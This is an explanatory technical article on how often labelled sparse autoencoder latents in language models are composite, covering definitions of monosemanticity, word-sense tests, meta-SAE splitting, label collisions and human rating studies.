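# Estimating how many labelled sparse autoencoder latents are composite

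## Latents, labels and the rate to be estimated

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few units from a large learned set. Researchers call these units latents (some papers say "features") and use them to describe what happens inside the model. For example, one latent responds to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences and another to coffee. A person or, more commonly, a second language model gives each latent a short label. The label works well if the latent is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one concept. On closer examination, some latents that seem monosemantic respond to two or more distinct concepts that no natural broader concept covers. These latents are composite, and how common they are among labelled latents is an open question.

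SAEs are widely used. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open set of SAEs covering every layer of Google's Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) offers the set to outside researchers for auditing and debugging models.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron produces one number for each input, so the obvious way to find out what it does is to collect the inputs that produce a high number. This works for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to kinds of input with nothing visible in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue,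 HTTP requests and Korean text.

One leading explanation is superposition. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that networks use this to store more features (properties of the input) than they have neurons. Each feature gets its own direction across many neurons. The features then interfere with one another, since the presence of one looks like the faint presence of others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features rarely occur together and interference stays low.

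Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all lie along two axes, so a reading along either axis mixes several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the architecture fixes the axes while training fixes the feature directions, and the two need not match.

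Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that chance collisions at random initialization can produce them even when neurons outnumber features. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single on-or-off neuron must represent four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires on feature A alone, the network predicts perfectly one time in four and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. SAEs train on squared error, which need not favour polysemantic solutions, although they can sometimes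 do equally well.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If features are directions, a method that finds the directions should find the features. An SAE takes the vector of activations x that a layer produces at one token and processes it in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for each latent i:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The matrix $W_e$ has one row per latent, and multiplying by it measures how strongly x points along each row. The vectors $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, and in a trained SAE nearly all latents are at zero on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the latents that remain:

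$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here m is the dictionary size, the number of latents in the SAE, and is normally much larger than the length of x. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that $f_i(x)$ measures how much the SAE uses latent i on this input, and $d_i$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two terms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), these are the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$ and a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent activations, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector with few latents. Researchers hope that this sparsity will produce monosemantic latents, but neither term measures whether a latent represents a single concept, so they have to check after training.

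Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. One latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When they searched for a similar neuron, they found only one with any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and it had a single such example. The 81% is an average over strong and weak activations. Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens with an activation above 5, but only 25% of those on which the latent is barely active. Bricken and colleagues doubted that their latents were completely monosemantic, and suspected that there was some polysemanticity in the low activations.

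### How a latent gets its label

Training gives each latent a number but no label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical way to write one. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they selected 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, marked the active tokens and listed their activation strengths. A language model, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct), read these and wrote a short description. A second model, the scorer, then used the description to predict which other passages activate the latent, though this test can miss some errors. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing the labels costs $200 per million latents, which explains why people seldom write them by hand.

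The label is therefore a guess from a few dozen snippets. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which applies SAEs to the study of tool use by AI agents, treats such labels as brief anchors for the reader rather than definitive names. Occasionally a label mentions a second concept. One of five labels that GPT-4 wrote for Cunningham and colleagues gives the number 5, then adds weaker activation on personal names and some nouns. A latent that responds to two concepts but has a label naming only one is a bigger problem.

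A latent can have a wrong label without being composite. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which proposes a better-trained explainer, describes a latent that had been labelled "third-person singular verbs". Text written to fit that label did not activate the latent, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. A better label completely fixes this case, but no label that names a single concept is right for a composite latent, however good the explainer.

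### The composite rate

The composite rate is a conditional proportion:

$$P(\text{composite} \mid \text{judged monosemantic}) = \frac{\text{composite latents judged monosemantic}}{\text{all latents judged monosemantic}}$$

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, of which 700 are monosemantic and 300 are composite. A rater first checks each latent by reading some of its activating examples. The rater passes 90% of the monosemantic latents (630) and 50% of the composite ones (150). The composite rate among the latents that pass is therefore 150/780, or 19%.

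A different first check gives a different rate for the same 1,000 latents:

| First check | Monosemantic latents passed | Composite latents passed | All latents passed | Composite rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Passes 90% of monosemantic, 50% of composite | 630 | 150 | 780 | 19% |
| Passes 80% of monosemantic, 20% of composite | 560 | 60 | 620 | 10% |
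| Passes 45% of monosemantic, 25% of composite | 315 | 75 | 390 | 19% |

The check that passes 80% of monosemantic latents and 20% of composite ones rejects 70 more monosemantic latents than the 90%/50% check, but roughly halves the composite rate. The check in the bottom row is stricter still, passing only 390 latents, yet its composite rate is the same as the 90%/50% check's. The odds that a passed latent is composite equal the odds in the whole dictionary multiplied by the ratio of the composite pass rate to the monosemantic pass rate. For the 90%/50% check this gives 3/7 × 5/9 = 5/21, or 5 composite latents in every 26 passed. A rater who rejects latents for vagueness, without getting better at spotting second concepts, will have a shorter list with the same proportion of composites.

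The composite share of *all* latents is a different number, and in the example it is 30% whichever check the rater applies. Two studies of the same dictionary could report 30% and 10% and both be right.

The share of uninterpretable latents, those for which nobody can find a coherent description, is also a separate quantity. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) report finding many latents they could not meaningfully interpret in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. If 200 uninterpretable latents were added to the example and all of them failed the 90%/50% check, the composite share of the dictionary would fall from 30% to 25%, because the denominator would now be 1,200, but the composite rate would stay at 19%. Users who find no sensible label for a latent know to be careful with it, whereas the tidy label on a composite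 latent that has passed the check gives them no reason to be.

### Why the rate matters to users of labels

At a composite rate of 19%, someone who picks a latent at random from the approved list has about a one in five chance of getting a label that leaves out a concept. Ronge and colleagues describe a latent in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B that is labelled "references to coffee" but is also active on the word "coffin". A monitor that used this latent to detect talk of coffee would raise a false alarm at the word "coffin". The label is also misleading for steering, which means strengthening or suppressing a latent while the model writes. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the latent and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, it used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Someone who relied on the label to explain the model's output would attribute the original "coffin" to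 coffee. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the case demonstrates this kind of failure but gives no estimate of how common it is.

A low composite rate would still not make labels safe to act on, because the rate concerns what activates a latent, and a user who wants to steer also needs evidence about the latent's effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in the small language model Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples support the label "AI self-disclaimer". When they added its direction at moderate strength, the model replaced its disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though the text was fully coherent in only a minority of samples. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found five cases with a strong causal effect in either monitoring or steering and zero effect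 in the other. It advises against triggering any automated action directly from a latent's activation.

### What the estimate depends on

Any estimate of the composite rate depends on the definition of composite, the examples shown, the rater, the latents counted and the dictionary size. The coffee latent, for example, responds to the token "coff", so it is monosemantic if "words containing *coff*" counts as one concept, but composite if concepts must be about meaning. Published definitions differ on this point.

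The choice of examples can hide a second concept. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a label that mentions only Socrates will look accurate. Bricken and colleagues warn of a similar problem with showing only the strongest activations, on which many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic. The judgement also varies with who or what makes it. Bricken and colleagues relied on one blinded annotator, a co-author, for their manual ratings, while Paulo and colleagues used language models for both labelling and scoring.

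The denominator must be defined with the same care. Bricken and colleagues set aside 460 of their 4,096 latents before further analysis, 168 that were never active on 100 million examples and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of the latents per layer were never active in their 10-million-token sample. A rater has no examples to read for a latent that is never active. Active latents are used very unevenly. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently active ones supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. If the most frequently active latents are composite more or less often than the others, a rate that counts every latent once will misstate how often a user encounters a composite one.

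The latents a dictionary learns depend on its size. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three, one firing mainly on letters, one mainly on digits and one on strings that encode ordinary text, and with 16,384 there were many more. Their small dictionaries also contained latents that seemed to fire on every instance of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries these split into separate latents for different contexts. A concept that shares a latent in a small dictionary may have its own in a larger one, so a composite rate measured at one size cannot be assumed to hold at another.

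## What counts as a composite latent

Researchers use several definitions to decide whether a latent like the one for "coffee" and "coffin" responds to two concepts or one, and these often give different answers for the same latent. Some researchers look for a single concept that covers everything the latent responds to. Others measure how similar the activating inputs are, check whether the latent distinguishes two senses of a word, or test whether its direction breaks down into simpler ones.

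### Choosing the concepts first

Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. A rater can turn this definition into a rule for classifying a latent by its activating examples. The latent is monosemantic relative to the set if one concept from the set covers the examples, composite if it takes two or more, and uninterpretable if no short list of concepts covers them.

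Whether a latent counts as composite depends on which concepts C contains. A latent that activates on plural nouns of every kind is monosemantic if C contains "plural nouns", but composite if C contains only "plural animate nouns" and "plural inanimate nouns". People who label latents use both levels of detail. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed expert-written labels for 722 latents and found "plural nouns" on 101, "plural animate nouns" on 36 and "plural inanimate nouns" on 19.

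Adding a broader concept to C can make a composite latent monosemantic, but never the reverse. A rater who picks the concept after reading the examples can therefore nearly always find one broad enough to avoid calling the latent composite. For example, the latent that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles could pass as a detector of proper nouns. One safeguard is to check whether the latent responds to other members of the broader category, since a latent that responds to neither Plato nor Paris does not detect proper nouns. The check should tolerate some gaps, because a general latent sometimes fails to respond to specific cases that a more specialised latent responds to instead (feature absorption).

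Similarity measures don't require a list of concepts. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes one for image models, the *MonoSemanticity score*. It passes the images that activate a latent through a separate encoder and takes a weighted average of the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors. The result still depends on how finely concepts are divided, but now the encoder determines this. If the encoder places all dogs close together, a latent for two breeds will look like a latent for one thing.

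A broad concept and a composite can also have the same average similarity. Suppose two examples of the same concept have a similarity of 0.8 and two examples of different concepts have 0.2. A latent split evenly between two concepts then scores about 0.5, and so does a latent for one broad concept whose examples all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another. If the second concept in a composite supplies only 5% of the examples, fewer than one pair in ten is mixed and the latent scores 0.74, close to the 0.8 of a clean latent.

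### Five hard cases

The table applies four definitions to five kinds of latent. The first two depend on whether one concept covers the activating examples, and differ in whether a word form, such as the string "cookies", counts as a concept. The third, the sense test, depends on whether the latent responds alike to two senses of a word. Under the last, a latent is composite if its direction splits into finer ones.

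| The latent is active on | Shared meaning | Shared meaning or word form | Sense test | Splittable direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates or Los Angeles | Composite | Composite | Does not apply | Probably composite |
| Plural nouns of every kind | Monosemantic if C contains "plural nouns" | Monosemantic if C contains "plural nouns" | Does not apply | Either |
| The word "cookies", for food or for browsers | Composite | Monosemantic | Composite | Either |
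| Blue squares only | Monosemantic | Monosemantic | Does not apply | Composite |
| Albert Einstein | Monosemantic | Monosemantic | Does not apply | Composite |

Only the Socrates and Los Angeles latent is composite under every definition that applies to it. A composite latent is active on inputs with either of two properties. The blue-square latent is a conjunction, active only when both properties are present, so either "blue" or "square" covers every example. Zhang and Wang describe less tidy conjunctions, such as a latent that is active on colour only alongside gendered language. The label "colour" would be too broad for this latent. A colour monitor built on the latent would miss most talk of colour, whereas a monitor built on a composite latent would raise false alarms.

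A composite latent can be hard to tell apart from a conjunction if A and B usually occur together. If they occur together in 95% of a composite latent's activating examples, a rater who reads 20 random ones has a 36% chance of seeing no exception and mistaking the latent for a conjunction. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that SAE training can favour composite latents when two concepts co-occur often enough, because combining them into one latent can reduce the reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Its detailed analysis relies on deliberate simplifications, such as directions that are exact sums of true concepts.

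### One word with several senses

Words with several senses are the most common source of dispute, partly because the mixed latents often have plausible labels. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) gives examples from SAEs for the language models GPT-2 large and Gemma 2 9B. One latent responds to "too" in the senses of "excessively" and "also", but its label mentions only excess. Another responds to "flash" as a sudden event and as Adobe's software, but its label leaves out the software. A third, for "cookies", has a label that mentions both recipes and web technology.

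As with "coff", whether all three are composite depends on whether C contains word forms. If it does, the first two just have bad labels, which could be corrected to "the word *too*" and "the word *flash*". That may be enough for someone studying how a model reads tokens, but for someone who wants to detect discussion of online privacy, a latent for the word "cookies" is composite whatever its label.

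Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, test whether latents distinguish a word's meanings. They distinguish polysemous words, which have several meanings, from polysemantic units, which have several functions. Their dataset has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" appears in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth. For each pair, they find the latent that activates most strongly on the word in each sentence. The two sentences should have the same top latent if the word's meaning is the same, and different ones otherwise.

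This tests the dictionary as a whole and cannot establish whether any single latent is composite. An SAE passes on "space" if its strongest latent differs between the two senses, even if another latent is active on both. The strongest latent may also be unrelated to the word's meaning, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. They found that an SAE with random activations gets the best possible score on the pairs with different meanings, because its strongest latent almost always changes, so they advise against using that score alone.

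### The finding that 18–36% of active latents blend senses

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, come closer to estimating a rate for latents. They asked how much apparent polysemanticity comes from shared word forms. They first compared how much neuron activations overlap for pairs of sentences that share a word but not a meaning, and for pairs that share a meaning but not a word. Activations overlapped more for the shared-word pairs in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

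They then looked for the same effect in SAEs. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a corpus in which people have tagged the senses of words, and chose two clearly different senses of each, with about ten sentences per sense. A latent counts as active for a word if it fires on more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. To compare the two senses, they use Cohen's d, the difference between the latent's average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

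$$d = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

A latent is sense-blind for a word if it fires for both senses and d is below 0.5. The share of active latents that blend senses in this way ranges from 18% to 32% across layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and from 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M. A GPT-2 dictionary four times as large gave similar figures.

The GPT-2 results for the smaller dictionary, which has about 32,000 latents, are as follows. The last column divides one average by the other.

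| Layer | Active latents per word | Sense-blind latents per word | Reported share | Ratio of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 10.4 | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 29.1% | 26.6% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 4.3 | 24.1% | 20.2% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 17.7% | 14.5% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 28.9% | 21.2% |

The reported shares are higher than the ratios, by nearly eight percentage points at layer 11. This would happen if Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a share for each word and then averaged the shares, so that a word with few active latents counted as much as a word with many.

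The denominator in either case includes only latents active on ambiguous words, not all latents, all labelled latents or all latents that a rater has judged monosemantic. It leaves out any latent that responds to none of the 407 words and counts a latent that responds to 200 of them 200 times. The 18–36% is therefore not a composite rate, and converting it into one would require knowing how many different latents are sense-blind and how raters judged their labels.

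The cut-off of 0.5 misclassifies latents in both directions. With ten sentences per sense, the standard error of d is roughly 0.45, so a latent that responds identically to both senses would exceed the cut-off by chance about a quarter of the time, and a latent with a true difference of 1 would fall below it about one time in seven. The test also excludes latents that respond to both senses but much more strongly to one. For example, a latent that responds strongly to edible cookies and weakly to browser cookies has a high d, so it is not sense-blind, though a rater could reasonably call it composite.

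### Latent 5132 and the case for word forms

Ait Hou and Hwa examine one sense-blind latent, number 5132 in the 32,000-latent dictionary at layer 8 of GPT-2. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, gives it the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but the latent is active on 47.5% of all inputs, far too many for so narrow a category. It is sense-blind for 232 of the ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell".

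Latent 5132 alone accounts for 232 of the about 1,100 sense-blind cases at layer 8 (407 words with an average of 2.7 sense-blind latents each), or about a fifth. Without it, the ratio in the last column of the table would fall from 14.5% to about 12%.

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that sense-blind latents are monosemantic for a word form, not for a concept. This fits a latent that responds only to the word "cookies", but not latent 5132, because "foot", "church" and "dance" have no word form in common. Their test shows that a latent does not distinguish two senses of a word, but that can be true of a latent that does not detect the word at all. A latent that is active on almost half of all inputs will often respond alike to both senses just because it is active so often. Latent 5132's label is misleading, but the evidence does not settle whether the latent has some other single function, several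 functions or none that a person could name.

Ait Hou and Hwa test separately for word forms, but report the results only for neurons. For each word, they rank neurons by how consistently they fire on it and how much more strongly they fire on it than on other words, and call the top neurons "form detectors". In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were strongly selective for one sense. The claim about sense-blind units needs the reverse figure, the share of sense-blind units that detect a single form. Ait Hou and Hwa also trained classifiers to recognise the word from the activations of sense-blind neurons. These classifiers were right about 85% of the time, but classifiers trained on random neurons did about as well. A direct check on the SAE would measure how much of each sense-blind latent's activation falls on one word.

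### When a direction splits into finer ones

The definitions so far concern what activates a latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, look instead at the direction a latent adds to the reconstruction. They took an SAE for GPT-2 small with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on its decoder directions. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents (meta-latents) and rebuilds each direction from four of them on average. Because there are far fewer meta-latents than directions, the meta-SAE has to find parts that many directions share.

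GPT-4o-mini labelled the meta-latents based on the latents that use them. The direction for Albert Einstein splits into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby splits into sports activities, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and two others. The direction for the Android operating system splits into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

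To check the splits, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The parts are clearly related to the latents, but the wrong options were random latents, so a broad hint such as "science" would often be enough to identify the right one. The meta-SAE also explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and much of what makes the Einstein direction specific to Einstein may be in the other 45%.

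A latent can split in this way without being composite. Nothing suggests that the Android latent is active on the names of Californian cities. That part more likely reflects an association with where Google is based, which helps predict text about Android. In general, a decoder direction is not enough to tell whether a latent represents "and" or "or". Let s be the direction for Socrates and l the direction for Los Angeles. A latent that is active on texts mentioning both should add s + l. A latent that is active on texts mentioning either has only one direction to cover both cases, and if that direction lies midway between s and l, it also points along s + l. A meta-SAE would split both latents into the same two parts, though only the second is composite. Telling them apart requires reading the activating examples.

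How far a direction splits also depends on factors other than the latent itself, such as the size of the meta-SAE and how the original SAE was trained. A meta-SAE with as many meta-latents as there are directions could give each direction its own meta-latent and split none of them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares standard SAEs with a Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. For the largest dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the standard SAE's directions but only 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's.

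Levinson treats splitting as a fault to correct during training. The method trains a meta-SAE alongside the main one and adds a penalty for each latent:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the direction $d_i$, and σ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is close to 1 if the direction is easy to assemble from shared parts and close to 0 if it is not. In the retrained SAEs, separate latents covered the two senses of "too", of "flash" and of "cookies", so reducing splittability helped with some composite latents. Levinson found these cases by searching for old latents that fire together with several new ones, so they do not show how often such splits occur.

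The separation is also less clean than the new labels suggest. The old "cookies" latent has a correlation of 0.74 with the new food latent and 0.88 with one of the new web latents. Both correlations are possible only if the two new latents correlate with each other at 0.32 or more, so they must be active on some of the same tokens. The web latent's label also includes weaker activation on food.

### Is there a canonical level of detail?

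All these disputes would end if there were one correct set of concepts to use as C. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

Such a set can exist in an artificial example. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. An SAE with six latents needs two active latents to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one, so sparsity pressure favours nine even though the network has six features. Anyone who knows how the network works can tell that nine is wrong. Zhang and Wang likewise assume that each layer has an appropriate number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents must omit or merge concepts, and one with more must leave latents unused or duplicate them.

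Some evidence also suggests that the parts of real latents are not arbitrary. Leask and colleagues found that their meta-latents have directions similar to those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents trained on the model's activations. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked almost as well as before. Two procedures with different training data therefore found similar parts. However, both were SAEs of about the same size, so their agreement is no reason to prefer that size over another.

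Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Adding latents of this kind tended to improve the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller SAE was missing information. Other latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Increasing the size of an SAE therefore adds missing information but also creates combinations of existing latents, and no size they tried gave a set of latents that was both complete and atomic.

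Splitting everything as finely as possible doesn't solve the problem either. When Levinson set the penalty weight to its highest value, reconstruction error rose by 13–20%, and latents fired together slightly more often than without the penalty. He attributes this to some directions sharing parts because the things they represent really are related. He also grants that it may be right for Einstein to have his own latent, even if the direction splits well.

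Canonical units may still exist. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and no very large SAEs, and they say they are uncertain. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and C can be chosen the same way. A study of grammar can treat plural nouns as one concept, while a privacy monitor has to separate browser cookies from biscuits. The composite rate is well defined in both cases, as long as the researchers write down C before anyone reads the examples.

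### Many latents with one label

The opposite of a composite latent is several latents sharing one label, which McCann calls descriptive collision. The two are independent, so a hundred latents can share the label "plural nouns" and each be monosemantic.

Label collisions were common among the 722 latents that McCann analysed, which come from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other latent. On average, someone who reads a label is about as uncertain which latent it belongs to as if there were seven equally likely candidates. The total of 722 is slightly inconsistent with McCann's counts of 470 latents for one model and 277 for the other, which would leave 746 after removing the only duplicate mentioned.

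The 82.1% figure overstates the problem for someone working with a single dictionary, because it pools two models and many layers. The 101 latents labelled "plural nouns" come from 18 different sites, and the same concept is expected to appear at several layers. Some labels are also repeated within one site. Ten latents at one site are labelled "she", and nine at another are labelled "promotes plural verb forms".

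Some of these latents probably differ in ways that the short label omits. Experts added notes to 70 of them, and 39 of the notes contain a qualification such as "mostly", "includes" or "except". For "plural nouns", the notes include "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts". These two notes narrow the label, as a conjunction does, rather than add a second concept, so the 39 notes are not a count of composite latents.

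Latents can also get similar labels because they do nearly the same thing. Zhang and Wang call one form of this sharding, in which latents add almost the same direction but are active in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two latents fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but only 7 times together, yet adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next token by a similar amount. Someone might label both "determiners", which would be a collision between two redundant latents, neither of which is composite.

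Collision affects how to count composite latents. A study that draws latents at random from McCann's set has a 14% chance of picking one labelled "plural nouns" on each draw, while a study that draws from the list of distinct labels has a 0.4% chance. If latents with common grammatical labels are composite more or less often than the rest, the two studies will report different rates for the same set.

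## What human rating studies measured

People have been rating SAE latents since 2023, and their ratings could help estimate the composite rate. Most of the rating studies, however, were designed to compare latents with neurons, or one kind of SAE with another. Such a comparison can still be valid when raters miss some second concepts, provided they miss them equally often on both sides, but every miss lowers an estimate of the composite rate. How much a rating reveals about second concepts depends on what the rater had to decide and whether a latent with two concepts could still get a good mark.

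### A 14-point rubric

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a blinded co-author rate latents using weak as well as strong examples. They divided each latent's range, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. The co-author formed one interpretation from all the intervals and from the next tokens that the latent makes more likely. He then scored individual intervals against that interpretation. In total, he scored 412 intervals across 162 latents and neurons, or about 2.5 each.

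The table lists the rubric's scored items. Its last two columns give invented but plausible scores for a latent that responds mostly to one concept and sometimes to another. The first of the two is for an annotator's interpretation that names only the main concept, and the second is for one that names both.

| Item | Maximum | Names the main concept | Names both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
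| Fit with the strongly active tokens | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Fit with the next tokens made more likely | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Next tokens that do not fit have clearly weaker effects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | 13 |

The items add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14 because a latent with a perfect fit on next tokens cannot also get the extra point for weaker exceptions. The median interval from a latent scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0. A score of 0 means that the annotator could not form any hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues describe latents that score above about 8 as quite interpretable. They give no confidence intervals for the medians.

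Both invented totals reach the median for latents. No item measures how many concepts the interpretation contains, so a second concept lowers the total only indirectly, through poor fit or low specificity. An interval that scored zero for fit with the active tokens could still reach 9 if everything else was perfect. A score of 12 is good evidence that a person can say something definite about a latent, but weak evidence that the latent represents only one concept.

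The rubric seems to penalise latents or neurons with many unrelated triggers. The median neuron scored 0, which would not have happened if annotators had accepted any list of concepts, because they would have found something to write for most neurons. But most composite latents that pass a first check probably fall in the wide range between a neuron that responds to a jumble of inputs and a latent with one concept and a few exceptions.

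Bricken and colleagues also found that strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones did. Second concepts could explain the difference, but the researchers suggest that the latent's direction may instead lie at a slight angle to the direction it should have. Unrelated inputs that share no concept would then activate it weakly. A poor score for a weak interval therefore doesn't show that the latent is composite unless the examples that don't fit have something in common.

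### Yes, maybe or no

Two studies from Google DeepMind in 2024 asked raters a single question instead of using a rubric. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared standard SAEs with a Gated design, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. Five raters judged 150 latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the latents in random order and weren't told which SAE, layer or part of the layer each came from. However, a technical problem revealed which Gemma latents came from attention layers. For each latent, the rater decided whether there was an explanation of its behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples", wrote the explanation down and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No".

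Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, and paired Gated and standard latents that had the same rater, model, layer and part of the layer. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), equivalent to moving 13 latents in every 100 up by one step. The interval for each model included zero, at −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma. The advantage was clearest for MLP layer outputs, at 0.40 (0.18 to 0.63), and close to zero elsewhere, but a difference that appears in one of three subgroups is weaker evidence than its own interval suggests. The researchers concluded that Gated latents are at least comparable to standard ones.

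The second study, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), came closer to measuring whether latents have second concepts. It introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, giving 405 ratings. The SAEs covered three designs, three layers, three parts of each layer and three levels of sparsity, with about 20, 75 or 150 latents active at a time. This time raters saw examples from the full range of activations and judged whether each latent was "mostly monosemantic".

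The share of each answer was similar across all three designs. With 135 ratings per design, a share near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and two designs could differ by up to about 12 points by chance. The ratings therefore rule out a large difference between designs but not a moderate one.

The word "mostly" matters more for the composite rate than the margin does. A latent that responds to Socrates in nine examples out of ten and to Los Angeles in the tenth is mostly monosemantic, so "Yes" is the right answer even though the latent is composite. The earlier study's wording is also lenient, since a rater could answer "Yes" as soon as one explanation covered the strongest examples. A "Yes" to either question therefore doesn't show that the rater looked for a second concept and found none.

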